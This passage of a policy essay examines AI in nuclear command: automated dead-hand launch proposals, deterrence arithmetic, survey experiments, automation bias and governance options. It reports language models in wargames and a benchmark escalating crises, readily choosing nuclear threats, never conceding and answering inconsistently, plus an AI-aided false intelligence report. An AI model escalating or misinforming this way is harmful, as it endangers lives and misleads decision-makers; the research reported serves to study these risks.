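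Lowther and McGiffin argue that their system does not give artificial intelligence the authority to decide, because a president has chosen every response in advance. They oppose using a general AI. Where the system does use AI, they want several algorithms of different design to assess the same data, and a human to step in if any disagree. But in automatic mode no one decides at the time whether the attack is real, so this is an automated launch system. They were plainer about this in 2019, when they wrote that their system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat.

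Advocates of automation have a stronger argument when they criticise the way humans would decide. Presidents do not take part in the military's nuclear war exercises, so the one person who can order a launch would have to learn in minutes, perhaps on the way to a bunker. Choices made calmly with advisers might well be better. But manual mode offers that benefit without letting the software fire.

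The safeguards are poorly suited to the system's purpose. When the algorithms disagree, a human has to step in, yet advocates want the system for situations in which humans may be dead, cut off or out of time. Several algorithms that read the same satellite's data can also all be wrong together, as they might have been in 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm in the Soviet warning system. A more basic problem is that automatic mode reacts to incoming weapons even if none have exploded and the president is alive. The fear of decapitation therefore supports a narrower system than Lowther and McGiffin propose. Their system also lacks the attraction of the Soviet design, which was that it waited before retaliating.

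The proposal met a hostile reception. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described it as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?* for War on the Rocks, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

### Making a suicidal threat believable

The commitment argument starts from the difficulty of making nuclear threats believable. If two states can destroy each other, using nuclear weapons over anything less than survival is irrational, and each knows that the other knows it. This is why the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make such a threat plausible, one of which is to bind oneself irrevocably. Handing the launch decision to a computer is close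 to the strongest form of this commitment, because the computer would launch regardless of the consequences. Defenders could use it as well as aggressors, since an American president might make such a commitment to protect Paris.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for a way to threaten war without promising certain suicide (Schelling, 1980). His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener takes a step that creates some risk of war and leaves the outcome partly outside anyone's control. A man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion is hard to believe, but if he starts rocking the boat, the companion has a reason to do as he asks.

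Schelling mostly had human processes in mind, such as sending troops into a contested city. But he also imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war. The owner tells the Russians the odds and demonstrates that nothing can stop the box until they meet his demands. In a footnote, Schelling adds that the more automatic the mechanism, the less reason the enemy has to drag out the crisis to test the owner's nerve.

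The box was a thought experiment. Unlike a dead hand, it creates a danger of war as soon as its owner switches it on. The daily chance of war therefore has to be small, so that the other side is likely to have time to comply.

### How small a risk is enough

Schelling also worked out how small the chance of war can be. Take a state defending something worth 20 to it, against a threatened war that would cost it 1,000. (The units are arbitrary.) If it gives way, it ends up with nothing. If it resists, it keeps the 20 unless war comes. With *p* as the chance of war:

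value of resisting = 20 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

This falls below zero once *p* exceeds 20 ÷ 1,020, or just under 2%. In Schelling's notation, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + X), where X is the loss from war divided by the value of the stake, which is 50 here.

Now suppose the defender thinks there is only a 1% chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, so it resists. The rival then announces that a computer will do the firing. The defender doubts this, but thinks that if such a machine exists and is running, it would fire nine times out of ten.

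| Defender's belief that the machine is really on | Chance of war if it resists | Value of resisting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a human decides) | 1% | +9.8 | Resist |
| 1% | 1.9% | +0.7 | Resist, barely |
| 10% | 9.9% | −81 | Yield |
| 50% | 45.5% | −444 | Yield |

A belief of about 1.1% that retaliation is automated is enough to change the defender's decision. Because war is so much worse than losing the stake, even a rather unconvincing claim of automation could work. But the same arithmetic limits the case for a machine, since a human leader whom the defender thinks 2% likely to fire would be just as effective. Automation changes the result only when the defender is almost sure that no person would fire.

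The threatener is gambling too. Suppose it would also gain 20 from winning and lose 1,000 from war. A machine that always fires when the rival defies the threat is then worth switching on only if the chance of defiance is below 2%. Schelling lists several reasons a rival might defy even a sound threat. For instance, the threatener may have misjudged what the rival wants, or the message may not have got through. If the chance of defiance is 10%, the machine's owner loses 82 on average. With a threat that carried only a 2% chance of war if defied, the owner would instead gain 16 on average, and the threat would be worth making as long as the chance of defiance was below 50%. Schelling's mathematics therefore supports making the smallest threat that works, whereas a machine programmed to fire without fail makes the largest.

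### Misread red lines and rival machines

A machine may also fire at a rival that has complied, because it misreads the rival's actions. Schelling compares this to a watchdog biting people who have not trespassed. Even if the rival is certain to yield, a 2% chance of such an error during the crisis cancels everything the threatener stood to gain.

Errors can weaken the threat. If the machine has a 1% chance of firing at a rival that gives way, giving way is no longer safe, and the risk of war the rival must face if it stands firm, for the threat to work, rises from just under 2% to about 2.9%. Fear of a malfunction adds to the pressure on the rival only if giving way gets the machine switched off, as it does with Schelling's box.

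If both sides automate, and each machine independently has a 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is 1.99%. At that risk, even the side that wins the dispute loses slightly more than it gains on average. The machines may also have incompatible instructions. One might fire if NATO aircraft approach and the other if Russian troops fail to withdraw. Theorists often compare such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, but if both do so, neither can avoid the crash.

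The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn foresaw this race in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion, deep underground, with a computer connected to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would destroy all human life. For a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would cover lesser offences, the United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. Kahn expected the Soviets to hurry out a list and a machine of their own. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

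According to the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he helped to found, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine would be frightening and inexorable, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He also rejected a version controlled by leaders, because he thought governments would refuse to spend billions on giving a few individuals such power over the world. He added that many people would regard building a Doomsday Machine as the most provocative act short of an attack.

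A dead hand would not end all human life, so part of Kahn's objection does not apply to it. It is closer to what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which the two sides automatically destroy each other if deterrence fails. Kahn thought this had many of the same drawbacks in less extreme form. He also considered it dangerous because some people had stopped finding it bizarre.

Kahn was confident that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine, partly because he thought both had too much to lose from upsetting the status quo. A government that wanted to change the status quo might see more use in an automated threat.

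### The Estonia experiments

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that in 2030 Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

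Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

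For the second study, the researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override and the stark wording could have exaggerated the effect. They used the milder wording for the MPs too. Each member of the public read one of the two threats, while each MP read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with the same threat under Putin's control.

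| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
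| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The results are mixed, however. The public found the automated threat more believable in both studies, but in the second it did not make them significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. These explanations are guesses after the fact, and a difference of 9 points in a group of 117 is only about ten people.

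Respondents also did not behave like the defender in the calculation. In the first study, 42–47% supported crossing Putin's line, though most of the sample thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon in response. Someone who puts that chance at only 10% and still wants to go ahead treats the attack as less than nine times as bad as backing down, while the calculation assumed fifty times. Some may have cared a great deal about NATO's promise to defend Estonia, and one nuclear weapon is less destructive than total war. Whatever the reason, support did not collapse at a 2% risk. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the shifts "meaningful but modest".

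The researchers also tested whether the threats caused a public backlash. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, compares them with a vague warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the public see Russia as more threatening. They also made people more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. The researchers had predicted that automation would make this backlash worse, but found no significant difference between the automated threat and the one that Putin controlled. Attitudes may already have been too hostile to move much further. At least by this measure, a state that would make an explicit nuclear threat anyway would therefore provoke little extra public hostility by automating it.

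Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because automation could raise the risk of nuclear use and reducing human control over such weapons is ethically doubtful. They want governments to prepare for an adversary that tries such automation.

These experiments give only limited support to the case for an American dead hand. In them, an aggressor threatens nuclear war to stop others from helping its victim. Automation should matter most there, because few people would believe that a human leader would start a nuclear war over such help. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is far easier to believe. An enemy planning to destroy American cities would be unwise to count on the survivors' restraint, so automation would add much less credibility.

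### Submarines, predelegation and the off-switch

Whether a country needs a dead hand depends on what would survive a first strike. Missile submarines are the most likely to survive, and Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening such second-strike forces, partly because a state that does not fear decapitation has less reason to automate. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a stronger second strike could deter an attack, but object that it would require radically changing modernisation plans and accepting many deaths in the first strike. The objection about deaths also applies to automated retaliation, which would not stop warheads already in flight.

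Submarines alone do not guarantee retaliation, because a surviving crew still needs an order, and the network carrying it might collapse. Predelegation, which gives officers advance authority to order a launch, can partly solve this problem, and an officer, unlike a machine, can at least wait, ask questions and doubt what the screens show. Outsiders do not know how much predelegation remains in the American system, so an attacker can't be sure that killing the president would prevent retaliation.

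A dead hand would therefore add little for the United States. The case is stronger for a state with few survivable weapons and leaders an enemy could kill in minutes, such as North Korea, whose nuclear law already provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks its command system. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion hosted by Jordan Schneider, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. It also considers whether future AI could make the oceans transparent. If so, submarines would be easier to find and the American case for automation would be stronger.

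Commitment has a different difficulty, because the rival has to know about the machine and believe in it. Schelling warned that a state that commits itself without getting the message across can condemn both sides to the worst outcome. Proof is hard to provide because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a government is unlikely to show an enemy its source code, for fear of exposing a weakness. They add that if automation brings leverage, governments have a reason to falsely claim to have automated. Their respondents didn't have to judge whether such a claim was true, because the scenario told them that the system was on. Even without proof, a rival that is only slightly convinced may back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation would be more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat who distrusts the army.

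A threat to retaliate automatically is less convincing if leaders can switch the machine off. In Lowther and McGiffin's design the president can choose between manual and automatic mode, so a rival could stand firm and expect the president to switch back before anything happened. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing but leave no way to stop a mistake. A machine meant only to guarantee retaliation after a first strike can keep the switch, because leaders killed in that strike could not use it. The least dangerous design would act only after nuclear explosions on the country's own soil and would let living leaders turn it off at any time. It could deter an attack on the leadership, but it would be useless in a dispute over Estonia, and a country with hidden submarines and officers ready to take over would have little need for it.

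## The case that a human launch decision is not enough

Even if every nuclear-armed state renounced automated launch and kept its promise, a president could still order a strike because software had mistaken space debris for a missile or drawn up a misleading list of options. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Some critics agree with that principle but think a ban on automated launch leaves most of the danger in place.

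Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and an official who is already worried reads a threat into the movement. A person makes every judgement, using accurate information from the software. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, slides for the Pugwash disarmament conferences, Lin (2025) notes that many nations have promised some form of "human in the loop" and asks how to define the phrase.

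### What is known about AI in nuclear command

Public sources suggest that AI is entering nuclear command slowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They cited NC3 cybersecurity as an example of nuclear work that continued. Most of the publicly known American warning software is still planned or in development. Old hardware has probably slowed adoption too, but the United States is now starting a modernisation that the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls long overdue.

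The most important details are secret. Outsiders do not know which models the American command system contains, what data they receive or how often they are wrong, and even less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. The lack of announcements is therefore weak evidence that nuclear-armed states are making little use of such models.

AI outside NC3 may matter more for now. Isabelle Williams points out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which could influence how leaders interpret a warning or an adversary's intentions. During the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount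 in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the system gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days to get.

It isn't public whether the output of such systems reaches nuclear planners. But a president's view of what Russia or China intends comes largely from ordinary intelligence, and that view affects how seriously the president takes an alarm. False intelligence that persuaded a leader there was a crisis could therefore make a false alarm believable, even if the warning system hadn't changed.

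Something like the first half of this has already happened. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it, according to anonymous sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The boarding did not go ahead, and nobody was close to using a nuclear weapon. But a machine's error had brought one nuclear-armed state close to boarding another's ship, and requiring a human to make the launch decision would not have prevented that.

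### Warnings and options

AI could weaken the American rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack, even if the sensors work as well as before. The Pentagon plans to combine satellite and radar data, and if one program processes both, a fault in that program could make both appear to show an attack.

In the earlier worked example, two simultaneous alarms on an ordinary day meant a 91% chance of attack if the sensors failed independently. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms instead came from the shared software and so appeared on both, two simultaneous alarms would mean only a 9% chance of attack. An officer who didn't know about the shared fault would still believe the chance was 91% and would give the president that estimate.

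The list of options can also influence a leader. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% of respondents preferred it to continuing the ground war. In a separate group told that it would kill two million, 27.6% did. Support was only four points lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

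The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for killing two million fell to 5.1%, but support for using one strike or the other rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look more attractive. The effect seems modest. If the 40% includes the 5.1%, about 35% chose the smaller strike, about three points more than when it was the only nuclear option. People were also answering for the second time, so some may simply have reconsidered.

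No AI took part in this experiment, and survey respondents don't have a president's briefings or advisers. A human planner could also arrange a list of options misleadingly. But the respondents saw accurate death tolls and still hardly distinguished between 100,000 deaths and two million. So a program that wrote strike options without factual errors could still influence the decision by choosing which options to list together.

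### How far people defer to machines

Excessive trust in automation has already contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). The military's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

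Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. When it came from the AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

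In 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. The civilians followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while the civilians switched almost equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

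Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that the civilians had more reason to take advice because they were worse at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, roughly what they would have scored by guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Officers at a warning centre may resemble the cadets, but a president, who has no way to check a satellite reading, is more like the civilians.

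Making the software more accurate may not help as much as one would expect. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose that software wrongly reports a threat in 1% of cases and officers catch 90% of these errors, so that one case in 1,000 gets through. Engineers then make the software ten times more accurate, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors. One case in 1,250 now gets through, which is hardly an improvement. (The figures are invented, and less complacent officers would gain much more.)

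Missile warning is unusually likely to produce this complacency. Attacks almost never happen, so software that reported "no attack" every day would build an excellent record. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A good record in peacetime is poor evidence of how the software would perform in a crisis, when officers would have the least time to question it.

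### Language models in simulated crises

Staff could use a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options long before anyone begins a formal launch procedure, so the model's advice in a crisis matters even if it has no part in the launch order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models, now several generations old, run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

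Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, has since put frontier models in charge of opposing states in crises that last many turns. As Jensen and colleagues report, the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. That would be a serious failing in an adviser, because ending a crisis can require concessions, as it did from both leaders in the Cuban missile crisis.

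Jensen and colleagues posed simpler questions in far greater numbers. For their August 2026 study, two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

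In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

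The models often gave contradictory answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to an escalation prompt all five times, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
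| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

On about four prompts in ten, DeepSeek sometimes recommends a nuclear option and sometimes doesn't, and an officer who asked only once would not learn this. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A user could reduce the randomness to get steadier answers, but that would mostly hide the problem. A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained, either. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

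The country being advised had a large effect on the models' answers. On average they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an American team that used such a model to play North Korea in an exercise might come away with an exaggerated idea of how readily Pyongyang makes nuclear threats, and the study gives them no way to check. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It significantly raised the rate for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT and GLM.

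Jensen and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and developers have since released newer models. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a good adviser does, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private signal to the other side. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study has no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent. It also cannot show whether officers would follow a model's advice on nuclear weapons. The aircraft experiments measure deference, but on a task in which mistakes have no consequences.

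### The argument that AI could reduce the danger

People make mistakes without AI too, and better software might prevent some of them. Horowitz (2026) makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, though he also sets out the opposing one. Software that recognised a launch faster would give leaders more time to think. It might also mean fewer decisions by tired or badly trained staff. A system that could recognise sunlight reflected off high clouds might never have raised the alarm that Petrov had to question in 1983.

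On Blair's schedule for an ICBM attack, about five minutes pass between the warning crews' report and the president's briefing. If AI saved three of those minutes, the president would have about nine minutes to decide instead of six. But ground radars would still detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, when the missiles come into view, so all the extra time would come before the radars could confirm the attack. The president could use it to gather advisers or call the other capital, but would have no more time than today to consider the radar evidence.

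Leaders also have to use the time that faster analysis saves to think. In the war with Iran, faster analysis helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly. A state that feared losing its missiles on the ground might similarly use faster warning to launch earlier. Williams, at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, worries that AI could shorten decisions so much that people have to rely on it just to keep up.

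Horowitz adds that people can also trust machines too little. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to start too high, fall too low after disappointments, and finally match how well the technology works. While trust is too low, officers might ignore software that had correctly recognised a false alarm. He still thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

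Horowitz doubts that militaries would adopt unsafe AI, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them. He expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be cautious. But he thinks vulnerable states such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might take more risks for the sake of speed, and those are the states whose leaders have the least time to correct an error. He also concedes that there is too little evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

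Both sides could be right about different systems. A filter for false tracks might make war less likely, and a program that ranks strike options might make it more likely, even though a person gives the order in both cases. Several proposals therefore try to limit the danger from the whole system.

### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could use any mixture of people, AI and older technology that kept the risk below that maximum.

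The idea comes from the safety rules for nuclear power stations. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. In the 1970s they began to estimate how likely accidents were, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The regulator explains the approach with the example of a skydiver. The rule requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, but the manufacturer can choose whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

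To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree. They start with a fault, such as an AI system reporting missiles that do not exist, and list each safeguard that might catch it. The chance of a launch is the chance that every safeguard fails. They repeat this for every kind of fault they can think of and add up the chances.

The table works through one such fault with invented numbers, assuming one serious false report per year.

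| | Everything as designed | People trust the AI too much | Backup shares some of the AI's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the backup system misses the error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90 |
| Chance that officers then miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the leader then orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of accidental launch per year | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 900,000 |

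In the first column, the system barely meets the ceiling. In the second, the software is no worse, but the people check it less carefully and the risk is 400 times higher. In the third, 1% of the false reports come from a fault that also affects the backup, and the risk rises elevenfold. All three systems have a human in the loop, so a rule that required only that would treat them as equally safe.

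However, nobody knows the real probabilities. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching many pumps, but they have very few serious nuclear false alarms to study. Testing could not fill the gap either. To show with 95% confidence that a whole system's chance of an accidental launch is under 1 in 10,000,000 per year, engineers would have to run it for about 30 million years without one. They would instead have to multiply the estimated failure probabilities of the separate safeguards, and a small error about how much the safeguards depend on one another can change the answer enormously.

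*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts who use highly accurate automation check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations and become worse at noticing its errors. An officer's chance of missing a mistake therefore changes as the officer gets used to the software, so engineers cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

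Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, but it is a stronger argument for drawing the event tree than for setting the ceiling. A state that has drawn one can see that two of its safeguards rely on the same software, and can fix that without knowing any of the probabilities.

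A ceiling on accidents would also not cover some of the danger that Slovic and Lin describe. A president might deliberately order a strike on a city because the list of options made 100,000 deaths look moderate. That launch would not be an accident, and it could happen even if every sensor and safeguard worked perfectly.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which require neither a number nor an agreement with rivals. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a state's nuclear and related systems to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI.

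Such a review would have to establish where the system uses AI and what depends on it. According to Williams, it would also have to question assumptions that guided earlier reviews and may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central and that testing can show whether a technology is safe. A state could conduct the review without revealing anything to its enemies.

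Reviewers could also test whether staff notice a false AI assessment fed into an exercise. The results would give some idea of the human failure rates that an event tree needs. Reviewers would have to keep the exercise well away from the live system to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979. Staff might be more suspicious in an exercise than on an ordinary night shift.

Reviews also have weaknesses. Few people are qualified to conduct them because, as Williams notes, the builders of frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Software can change between reviews, so a system that passed in January might contain a different model by June. A government can also ignore the findings, and if they are secret, few people will know that it has. Reviews therefore do little to restrain a government that has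 decided to take the risk, though they can help one that wants to find its mistakes.

### Keeping AI out of named functions

States could also bar AI from particular jobs, whoever gives the final order. Kimball would bar it from choosing nuclear targets. Others might also bar it from judging whether a launch is an attack or recommending a response, while still letting it protect networks from hackers or predict when equipment will need repair. Such a rule is easy to explain, and a commander can follow it without calculating anything.

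Defining AI is harder. Horowitz notes that people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it works, as they did with chess programs. A rule would therefore last longer if it named the task rather than the technique, for example by forbidding any software to rank strike options. But a strict version would require the Pentagon to remove software it already uses to present options, while a loose version might permit almost any software as long as a person still made the choice.

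Excluding AI from nuclear command also doesn't stop it from influencing a launch decision from outside. The false report about the Chinese ship was an ordinary intelligence report, which such a ban would not have covered. Extending the ban to all the intelligence a president might read in a crisis would be unrealistic, because AI is now part of everyday military analysis. And a ban on AI in early warning would rule out software that might prevent false alarms. Saltini and Pan think such bans create a false sense of security, because they don't ensure a low risk of an accident.

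A narrower exclusion would avoid some of these problems. A state could use AI in early warning but keep at least one route from sensor to officer that shares no software with it. This would restore the independence that makes two simultaneous alarms convincing. The state would have to pay to maintain equipment and train crews that the AI had supposedly made unnecessary, but officers could check the AI's output against that separate route, much as officers checked the warning against other information in the false alarm of November 1979.

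## The case against a binding international rule

A government can renounce automated launch, or keep one warning channel free of AI, without asking anyone else. Nuclear-armed states mostly resist making such commitments internationally binding. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions.

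### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites those states to tell other countries, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put this into practice. Finally, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps that reassure rivals without limiting weapons by treaty), and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

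*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that the resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". Voting against it was therefore not the same as voting against a treaty, but a state that refuses a recommendation is unlikely to accept an obligation with the same content. The reasons governments gave for their votes are some of the best public evidence of why they resist a rule.

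The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

| Nuclear-armed state | Vote | Reason given |
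|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | Too little on the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; key terms undefined; mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None recorded |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states, according to Mennesson and Harjani |
| India | Abstained | Complex subject; no shared understanding of some concepts; AI could improve nuclear command |
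| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores risks outside command systems and differences in how states run and disclose theirs |

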